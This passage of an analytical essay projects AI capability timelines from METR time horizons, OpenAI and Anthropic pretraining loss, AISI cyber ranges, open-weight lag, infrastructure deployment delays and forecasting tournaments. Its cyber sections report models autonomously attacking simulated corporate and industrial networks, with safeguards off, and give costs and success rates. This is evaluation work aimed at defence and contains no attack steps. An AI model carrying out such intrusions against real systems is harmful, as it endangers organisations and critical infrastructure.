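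METR's November update partly fixes this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks that need judgement. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The models were still improving exponentially on some tasks with checkable answers.

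Reinforcement learning works poorly when nobody can tell quickly and clearly whether an attempt succeeded, and deciding which direction research should take next is a task of that kind. Because choosing directions is a large part of what the best researchers do, it is hard to predict from a trend in coding when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a well-known sceptic of fast timelines, welcoming the more creative tests and saying the shortfall was no surprise.

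Technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is enormous even within ordinary research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs inside their own companies. He converts ECI scores into time horizons and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. The figure from OpenAI's internal work is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. The two figures may be for different models, which would explain part of the ratio. When Naam compares like with like, the benchmark figure is still 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

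This comparison has problems. METR never measured the 26.7-hour figure, which is reconstructed from another index, and Naam acknowledges that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. Benchmarks exclude impossible tasks, but in an office they lower the success rate at every task length. Still, a company considering whether it could manage without its engineers has to handle the requests it actually gets, including badly specified ones, so Naam's data are closer to what the Automated Coder threshold is about.

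How much this should move a forecast date depends on whether the gap is stable. If real work always trails the benchmark by a factor of 33, it is five doublings behind, which at 3.6 months per doubling delays each date by a year and a half. If the gap is growing, as Naam thinks, the benchmark trend has the wrong slope, and adding a fixed delay won't correct it. Naam's evidence that the gap is growing covers only June to October 2026, which is too short a period to settle the question.

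### Pretraining loss

Another way around the shortage of tasks is to use a measure that doesn't require them, the *pretraining loss*. In *pretraining*, which comes before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next, measured on text that it wasn't trained on. Lower is better. The exponential of the loss is the *perplexity*. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice between four equally likely tokens.

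Measuring loss doesn't require timing people on tasks, and a text stays difficult for models longer than an exam does. Companies seldom publish their models' loss because competitors could use it to judge their progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that companies should compare their losses and use them to inform shared safety standards.

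Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR fitted a line with a bend in it to 13 of these models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At those rates, the loss falls further in eight months of the new trend than in four years of the old one.

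The ratio of seven is unstable because its denominator is so small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and real improvement would have looked like no improvement. If the change hid just 0.02 of improvement a year, counting it would reduce the ratio from seven to less than four. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the graph could be an artefact of measurement. The post's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a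 small amount of text.

A loss that falls seven times as fast also doesn't mean that abilities are growing seven times as fast. As Yudkowsky pointed out when the chart appeared, nobody has a reliable way to translate a given loss into abilities.

Even if the bend is real, it might have a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the line bends almost exactly in March. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to be more convincing than this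 one.

The objection is strong because it accounts for both the flat stretch and the drop. The chart shows almost no improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. If a company makes little progress for years and then catches up, extending its trend from after the bend is especially misleading.

Anthropic's loss didn't go flat as OpenAI's did, so its data offer a partial test of whether OpenAI's bend came from catching up. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that OpenAI's flat years may explain part of the difference. The two companies used different texts, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Catching up therefore seems to explain a good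 part of OpenAI's bend, though perhaps not all of it, and Anthropic's curve is a better guide to the industry's pace.

If OpenAI's base models began improving several times faster in early 2026, the ECI and METR's own capability index, the MCI, should have risen faster too, but Techkoll reports that neither did. Earlier, capability had risen without a similar improvement in loss. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

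Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that had less review than METR's reports. They suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing out more reasoning before they answer. Benchmarks such as those in the ECI let models write at length, so a model can score higher by reasoning better even if its loss barely changes. OpenAI's models have relied on the two kinds of improvement to different degrees over time. If that is right, the ECI's steady rise could hide a shift, in which better reasoning drove the gains up to late 2025 and better pretraining has driven more of them since.

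The hypothesis fits what is known, but it was offered only as a possibility. If it is right, the ECI trend stayed steady because one source of progress took over as another weakened, which may not happen again. Both sources could also run at full speed together, in which case the line would bend upwards with little warning. OpenAI's next few losses should help to distinguish catching up from lasting acceleration, since a backlog eventually runs out. Its newest internal model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit, has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the backlog, if that's what it is, hadn't run out by November.

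## Projecting cyber capability

Trend methods apply more easily to cyber operations than to most other domains, because an attempt to break into a system either works or doesn't, and researchers can time human professionals on the same task. Forecasters can use four kinds of measurement: the length of security task an AI can complete, how far it gets through an attack on a simulated network, what each success costs, and how many flaws it finds in real software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, has the fullest public series. It had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

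### Time horizons on security tasks

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies METR's time-horizon method to self-contained exercises in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates for the rest. It reports horizons at 80% success and limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, to test old and new models under the same conditions. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

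The token limit strongly affects the measured time horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises a similar study that the safety research firm Lyptus Research ran with ten security professionals. With two million tokens, the best models of February 2026 had a 50% horizon of about three hours. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, rerunning one model's failures with ten million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so this increase equals about ten months of progress. Real attackers can use as many tokens as they like, so a forecast based on capped horizons will tend to date the threat too late.

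In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The faster estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving out any one of them gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software tasks over the same period. But the starting date matters, as it does for METR. Lyptus's doubling time is 9.8 months if the trend line starts in 2019.

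Then, in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat both of AISI's trends by a wide margin. The exercises were too easy to measure how wide. Only six take a human eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it can no longer use this series to find out.

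### Attacks on whole networks

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network for testing attack or defence. Ranges test whether a model can plan a long attack, link the steps and recover when something fails, which short exercises don't test well. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and starts after the attacker has access to the network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

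Counting the steps a model completes lets forecasters track progress before any model finishes the range. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it averaged 22 steps, but that average is a little misleading because the three complete runs contributed 96 of the roughly 220 steps. The seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower. A capability can therefore first appear between product releases.

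Completed attacks can go from rare to routine very quickly. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and a model can't recover from a mistake. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes about 3% of its runs. At 99% per step, it finishes about 72%. Real models do recover from some mistakes, but a smooth improvement in reliability can still look like a sudden leap to anyone who counts only finished attacks.

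AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Zero Energy imitates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberate way in. AISI expected the range to last "for a lot longer" than it did, as Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

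AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the numbers:

| Model | Runs solved | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | $168 |

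An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The two Astra models did original security research and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do on its ranges before.

Several test conditions helped the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and although the network had automated controls, no security team was watching it. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it gave them no login details. It is therefore hard to tell how good the models are at getting into a network from outside, rather than moving through it once inside, and AISI plans to test the two separately. The lack of internet access made the attack harder. The network was also smaller than most companies', which gave the models fewer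 ways in but less to navigate.

This result doesn't meet the cyber threshold in the template definitions above, because Zero Energy is a single network with no active defenders and AISI didn't compare the models' speed with people's. (The network took humans five months to build, which some news coverage misreported as the time they needed to do what AI did in five hours.) OpenAI's own threshold is lower. In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities, and by 17 November it had rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical. AISI says its results support that rating, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

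### Success per dollar

Cost shows who could afford to use a capability, and how often. The useful figure is the cost per success, which is roughly the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. An attempt that costs $100 and works one time in ten costs $1,000 per success. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on Zero Energy, so its cost per success was the same as its cost per attempt. The median run cost $168, which would buy less than two hours of work from a professional who charges $100 an hour, and the cheapest run cost about $50.

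A cheap attempt can achieve very little. AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens on a range costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, but V4-Pro didn't get as far through The Last Ones as Sonnet 4.5 did. Unlike the other measures, cost stays informative after models beat a test. The success rate on Zero Energy can't go above 100%, but the price fell by 60% from one Astra model to the next.

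### What the earlier trends predicted for December

A forecaster working in March 2026, before Mythos Preview, could have used the published doubling times. The Zero Energy result came fourteen months after Sonnet 4.5's release. At 4.7 months per doubling, that is three doublings, which turns 16 minutes into just over two hours. The last column below shows when each trend reaches 20 hours, the estimated length of The Last Ones. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say exactly how much harder, so 20 hours is a cautious figure.

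| Trend | Starting point | Doubling time | Horizon in December 2026 | Reaches 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 16 minutes at 80%, September 2025 | 8 months | 54 minutes | November 2029 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 16 minutes at 80%, September 2025 | 4.7 months | 2.1 hours | March 2028 |
| Lyptus | 3.1 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 5.7 months | 10 hours | May 2027 |

The December result came about 15 months earlier than AISI's faster trend implied, and about three years earlier than the slower one implied. The 80% rows are the fairer comparison because the Astra models succeeded every time. Twelve successes in a row would happen only about one time in twenty if the true success rate were 78%, though they don't prove perfect reliability.

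Part of this gap comes from the forecaster's starting figures. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time, and if the best one had a horizon twice as long, AISI's faster trend would reach 20 hours nearly five months sooner. The token limit matters more, and a forecaster who had allowed for larger budgets would have been much less surprised. Starting Lyptus's trend from its ten-million-token figure of 10.5 hours gives a 20-hour horizon by July 2026, before the Zero Energy result, although only at 50% success.

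Bigger token budgets can't explain all of the progress, though. Opus 4.6 had up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones and still completed only half the steps on average. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range that the Astra models beat within months. Progress probably did speed up after February, but these data can't show exactly how much. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

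### Flaws in real software

Every network in these tests was artificial. FrontierCyber, a set of challenges from the AI security company Irregular, uses real software and hardware, and models have to discover flaws that nobody has told them about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models that had such different results on Zero Energy:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
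|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On Zero Energy, performance went from total failure to total success between these models. Here it improved a lot, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty grades are a poor guide to what is difficult for an AI. A forecaster who had only one of these tests would judge progress over the same few months quite differently depending on which test it was.

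The other approach is to count the flaws that people find and fix. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, on how many there are. Big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand in one month. A British government pilot that used AI to search official networks found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical.

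Counts of software flaws found with AI are real-world data, but they are hard to extrapolate. They rise when more people search, even if the AI stays the same, and they could fall after a few years as old flaws run out. They also count a trivial bug the same as a disastrous one. A single weakness in widely used cryptography, of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, may matter more than a thousand ordinary bugs.

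### Official projections

Intelligence agencies publish forecasts too, and British ones use a fixed vocabulary for probability. The *PHIA yardstick*, named after the office that sets standards for British intelligence analysis, assigns each phrase a range:

| Phrase | Probability | Example from the NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
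| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | – |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences don't improve |
| Likely | 55–75% | Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 |
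| Almost certain | 95–100% | AI continues to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective to 2027 |

"Unlikely" here means about a 30% chance, which is far too high to ignore for a serious attack, even though people often use the word to mean "don't worry about it".

That judgement about automated attacks comes from NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, which added that skilled people would have to stay involved. Nineteen months later, the Astra models attacked a hardened network from start to finish with nobody involved. This does not by itself show that the forecast was wrong, because the NCSC was assessing the threat from real attackers and Zero Energy was a test with no defenders watching. The best-known real case fits the forecast fairly well. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity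 AI Time Horizons*, AI automated 80–90% of the operations and people did the rest. Events with a 30% chance also happen quite often. Still, the forecast now looks too low, though the NCSC document also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

The newer judgements run to 2028. In June 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thought attackers would "likely" use AI against known flaws in old technology at scale. On 3 November it called an infrastructure ransomware attack with AI-powered malware "highly likely", as Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review*. The second forecast needs only one attack to come true, whereas "at scale" needs many, so the higher probability doesn't mean that the NCSC had become more worried. The NCSC also thought it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber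 operations by 2028. All these judgements would be hard to score, because someone would have to establish that the malware was "AI-powered" or the use "routine".

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave a much shorter timescale on 22 June 2026. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) reports that officials called for urgent action because AI was about to make hacking far more powerful. The warning, remembered as "months, not years", contained two claims. One, quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), was that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". The other, quoted by Martin, was about AI transforming attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months".

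The first claim held up well, since models beat AISI's hardest range within months. The second is harder to judge. By early November officials could cite the surge in discovered flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Because neither claim named an event or gave a probability, the warning is harder to prove wrong than the NCSC's 2025 forecast, but also less informative.

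The NCSC responded to AISI's Zero Energy result the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's central judgement, that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic standards. This judgement is too vague to score, because "possible" isn't on the yardstick and "a proportion" could mean 2% or 40%. The NCSC was clearer about older forecasts, warning that an organisation's analysis of its cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date. It also cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

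### When open models catch up

The best cyber models are *closed*, meaning people can use them only through the developer, which can monitor users and block requests. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer can't take it back. A forecaster interested in wide access therefore needs a second date, the frontier date plus the time open models take to catch up.

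AISI measured that lag in July 2026 by matching each leading open model with earlier closed models that performed about as well. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 from February on the short exercises, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. Lyptus's figure for an earlier GLM model, 5.7 months, falls within this newer range. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

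OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, one with similar cyber ability would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The longer lags seen in 2025 would extend that to mid-September. Counting from GPT-6 Astra, which solved the same cyber range, should make the dates somewhat earlier. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC also expects open models to have comparable abilities during 2027.

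The calculation assumes that open developers can reproduce the latest jump as quickly as they reproduced ordinary progress. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict this, because the open models it tested had caught up with models from before April. A constant lag also means a bigger gap in ability when the frontier moves faster. If horizons double every 4.7 months, models that are four to seven months behind can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter than frontier models can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would mean tasks 4 to 11 times shorter, and open developers would have to speed up a great deal to keep the lag from growing.

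Wide access could also come sooner, for instance if somebody stole a closed model. The lag gives defenders time only if they can use the closed models meanwhile. OpenAI offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer cyber restrictions, but other organisations may get the relevant abilities no earlier than their attackers.

### From capability to harm

A forecast of when AI cyber capabilities will be widely accessible doesn't predict when they will cause widespread damage. Someone has to choose to attack, the target has to be vulnerable at that moment, and the attack has to cause damage before anyone stops it. AISI's cyber ranges don't measure whether a model could avoid detection, stay in a live network or cause serious harm there.

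An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers who searched its code with OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws, and the project released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass exploitation.

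This counts against the simplest forecast, in which AI finds a flaw in most of the world's websites and disaster follows within days, but it is weaker evidence about the next case. Some break-ins come to light much later than five days. The people who found these flaws also reported them, and defenders reacted unusually hard, accepting some harm to themselves. A flaw that criminals found first, in software that gets less attention, could turn out worse.

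Whether better AI increases the damage from cyberattacks depends largely on whether attackers exploit flaws before organisations fix them. Suppose attackers need three days to exploit a flaw after its fix becomes public, and 60% of organisations install the fix by then, leaving 40% exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to six hours, and only 10% of organisations can patch that fast, 90% are exposed. But if AI also helps 70% of organisations to patch within six hours, only 30% are exposed, fewer than at the start. The attackers' abilities are the same in the last two cases, so forecasters can't predict exposure from a capability forecast alone.

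Martin reports that the NCSC believes the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control their own systems and can change them, but that they must invest to realise this advantage. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC now asks organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. Many organisations are still far slower than that. Even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that already have a fix, and in 2025 the NCSC thought it almost certain that a divide would open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't.

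## Projecting performance in infrastructure and strategic decisions

No data series like METR's tracks how well AI can run a power station or advise a president. A forecaster can still estimate a date by splitting the ability into parts, finding the closest existing measurement for each part, and adding the time between a successful test and real use. Each step adds uncertainty, so the range of dates should be wider than those for coding or hacking.

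### Attacking, defending and operating

"AI exceeds humans at infrastructure" could mean that AI is better at attacking, defending or operating power, water, transport and industrial systems. An attacker doesn't need permission and only has to succeed once. A defender has to repair equipment that often can't stop running, and an operator has to avoid serious mistakes for years.

Attack is the easiest of the three to measure. AISI's cyber range Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In AISI's March 2026 results, the best models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got past the third. Within months, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed all seven. An earlier version had failed, but it got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Going from about one step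 to seven is a big improvement, but it doesn't provide a doubling time that anyone could extrapolate.

Attackers can take over the controls without causing lasting damage. In December 2015 attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within hours by operating substations manually. A forecast of a long blackout therefore needs a later date, or at least a lower probability, than a forecast of a successful break-in.

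Defence has no comparable public series. AI is finding flaws quickly, but a plant that runs day and night may have to wait for its next planned shutdown to install a fix, and some old controllers will never get one because their makers no longer support them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, who thinks AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. Even if it catches up, a plant will become safer only as fast as its owner can install the fixes.

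The evidence on operating infrastructure comes from specialised programs rather than general models such as Claude. RTE, the French grid operator, runs a contest called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs manage a simulated grid in five-minute steps. In one part of the 2020 contest, a simulated opponent also disconnected power lines. The winning program, from the Chinese company Baidu, didn't keep the grid running through every test scenario.

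In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI control a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. The AI adjusted valves that staff had previously set by hand because ordinary automatic control couldn't handle them. This shows that narrow automation can work without anything close to general AI. But one column is very different from a regional grid, and the test didn't compare the AI with a crew handling unexpected faults.

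### Why use comes years after ability

Yokogawa and a Japanese university developed the learning method behind the plant's AI in 2018. The field test followed in 2022, and the plant adopted the system permanently in 2023. It therefore took five years to go from the method to permanent use on one column, even though the plant's owner wanted the system.

Part of the delay comes from the time it takes to show that serious failures are rare. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that an AI causes fewer than one serious failure per ten years of running a control room. If failures occur independently, an AI that averages exactly one per ten years has an e^(−T/10) chance of completing T control-room years without one. This chance falls to 5% when T is about 30. The trial therefore needs ten control rooms for three years, or thirty for one year, with no serious failure in any of them. A smarter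 AI can't shorten the trial much, because it doesn't change how often winters and storms occur. Simulators can produce storms faster, but they cover only the kinds of trouble their designers included.

Developers would meanwhile replace the model several times. The operator would then have to choose between running an old, approved model and repeating some of the tests with a new one.

Old equipment adds more time. A control room may depend on decades-old devices that have too few sensors to show an AI what is happening, or that give it no way to send commands. A utility might need a year of simulator trials, a year in which the AI only advises the staff, a year for approval and a year to replace equipment. That takes four years in sequence, or perhaps two and a half if some of the work overlaps. If AI first became good enough in mid-2028, it would start running that utility's grid between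 early 2031 and mid-2032. Attackers skip these steps, so AI will probably be a serious threat to infrastructure well before it operates much of it.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026 a run of technology failures in the United States made many people wonder whether AI was already breaking things. Microsoft's email and office tools went down worldwide. On Friday 13 November a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency also had failures by the following Tuesday.

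Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack. These denials came within a week, so they are weaker evidence than a finished investigation, but several of the companies named a specific fault, which is more convincing than a denial alone. Microsoft found a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI agents were not responsible. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update. In *Outages keep piling up*, Whittaker (2026) draws on more than a decade of cybersecurity reporting, says big outages almost never turn out to be attacks, and blames long underinvestment in ageing systems.

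AI had an indirect role in at least one case. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's outage happened because some systems did not come back up when they were patched after October's PHP alert. Senator Mark Warner said there was good reason to think the disruptions in general were side effects of making systems safer, but the evidence for that is thinner. Microsoft began installing its fix before the PHP alert and hasn't said what the fix was for.

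Clusters also happen by chance. If newsworthy outages struck independently, once a fortnight on average, a given calendar week would have a 0.18% chance of containing four or more. The chance of at least one such week would be about 9% over a year and 60% over a decade. November's cluster was larger than four, though few people would have noticed Marriott's sign-in problems in a quieter week. Once people are looking for a pattern, they find more to add to it. PBS News' *Could everything be broken?* (2026) mentions a capsized cruise ship, drones over an air base and a bomb near an ethanol plant, all from the same Friday.

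Anyone forecasting "the first major outage caused by AI" therefore has to decide whether to count attacks by an AI, mistakes by an AI that runs the system, and botched repairs of flaws that AI found. By Clayton's account, the NSA's outage was only the last of these. The forecast also needs to specify who will judge the outcome and how long after an outage they will wait to do so, because the first explanation may change.

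### Why strategic judgement is hard to measure

Strategic judgement means choosing well among uncertain options, often while an opponent is trying to make the choice fail. Distinguishing an adviser who is right 60% of the time from a coin toss takes about 200 decisions by the usual statistical standards, and no government faces that many comparable crises. If it takes five years to tell whether a decision was good, the evidence on a 2026 AI will not be available until 2031, when nobody uses that AI any more. Even then, people may disagree about whether the decision was right, since a good choice can end badly.

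An AI with a good record can also start losing once opponents study it. The 2023 paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained only to exploit the weaknesses of KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. Amateurs could beat this program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. A rival state would have a strong reason to look for similar weaknesses in an AI that advises generals.

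### Forecasting tournaments

Predicting world events is the part of strategic judgement with the best data. ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It uses the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

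In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested parity in late 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028). A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected parity in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

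AI may have reached parity with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. In a test of equal accuracy, the best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and the submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove equality, and AI could still be somewhat worse.

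Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single round in 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update. Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying prediction markets, whose prices ForecastBench shows to its participants on about half the questions. This objection is serious, even though the company has a commercial interest in the answer, and Dominus (2026) tested it in *The Copier Line*. The table gives scores on the market questions, converted to an index where higher is better.

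| Forecaster | Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Most of the apparent skill of ForecastBench's own models came from the market price, and they would have done better by copying it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 did worse than the market. None demonstrably beat it once Dominus adjusted for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close. The best AI system therefore seems to add something to the market price, about as much as the humans did. But with hundreds of entries, one could rank first by luck. A superforecaster noted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that, given enough attempts, one system would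 eventually pass the human mark by chance.

A more recent comparison with humans comes from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, where a team of the best bots faced ten professional forecasters on 99 questions in spring 2026. The bots scored −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal performance, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, so the near-tie depends partly on combining several bots' forecasts.

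The two tests suggest that the best AI systems are roughly level with expert humans on short-term questions with clear answers. It is still unclear whether they are ahead, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. An adviser also has to forecast what would happen under each option, but a tournament can only score forecasts about the chosen option.

### Wargames and negotiation

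Games let researchers repeat a strategic situation many times. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances in private and then move armies simultaneously. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. This is good evidence of bargaining skill, but Diplomacy has fixed rules and an agreed winner. Cicero's opponents also didn't know they were facing an AI, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses.

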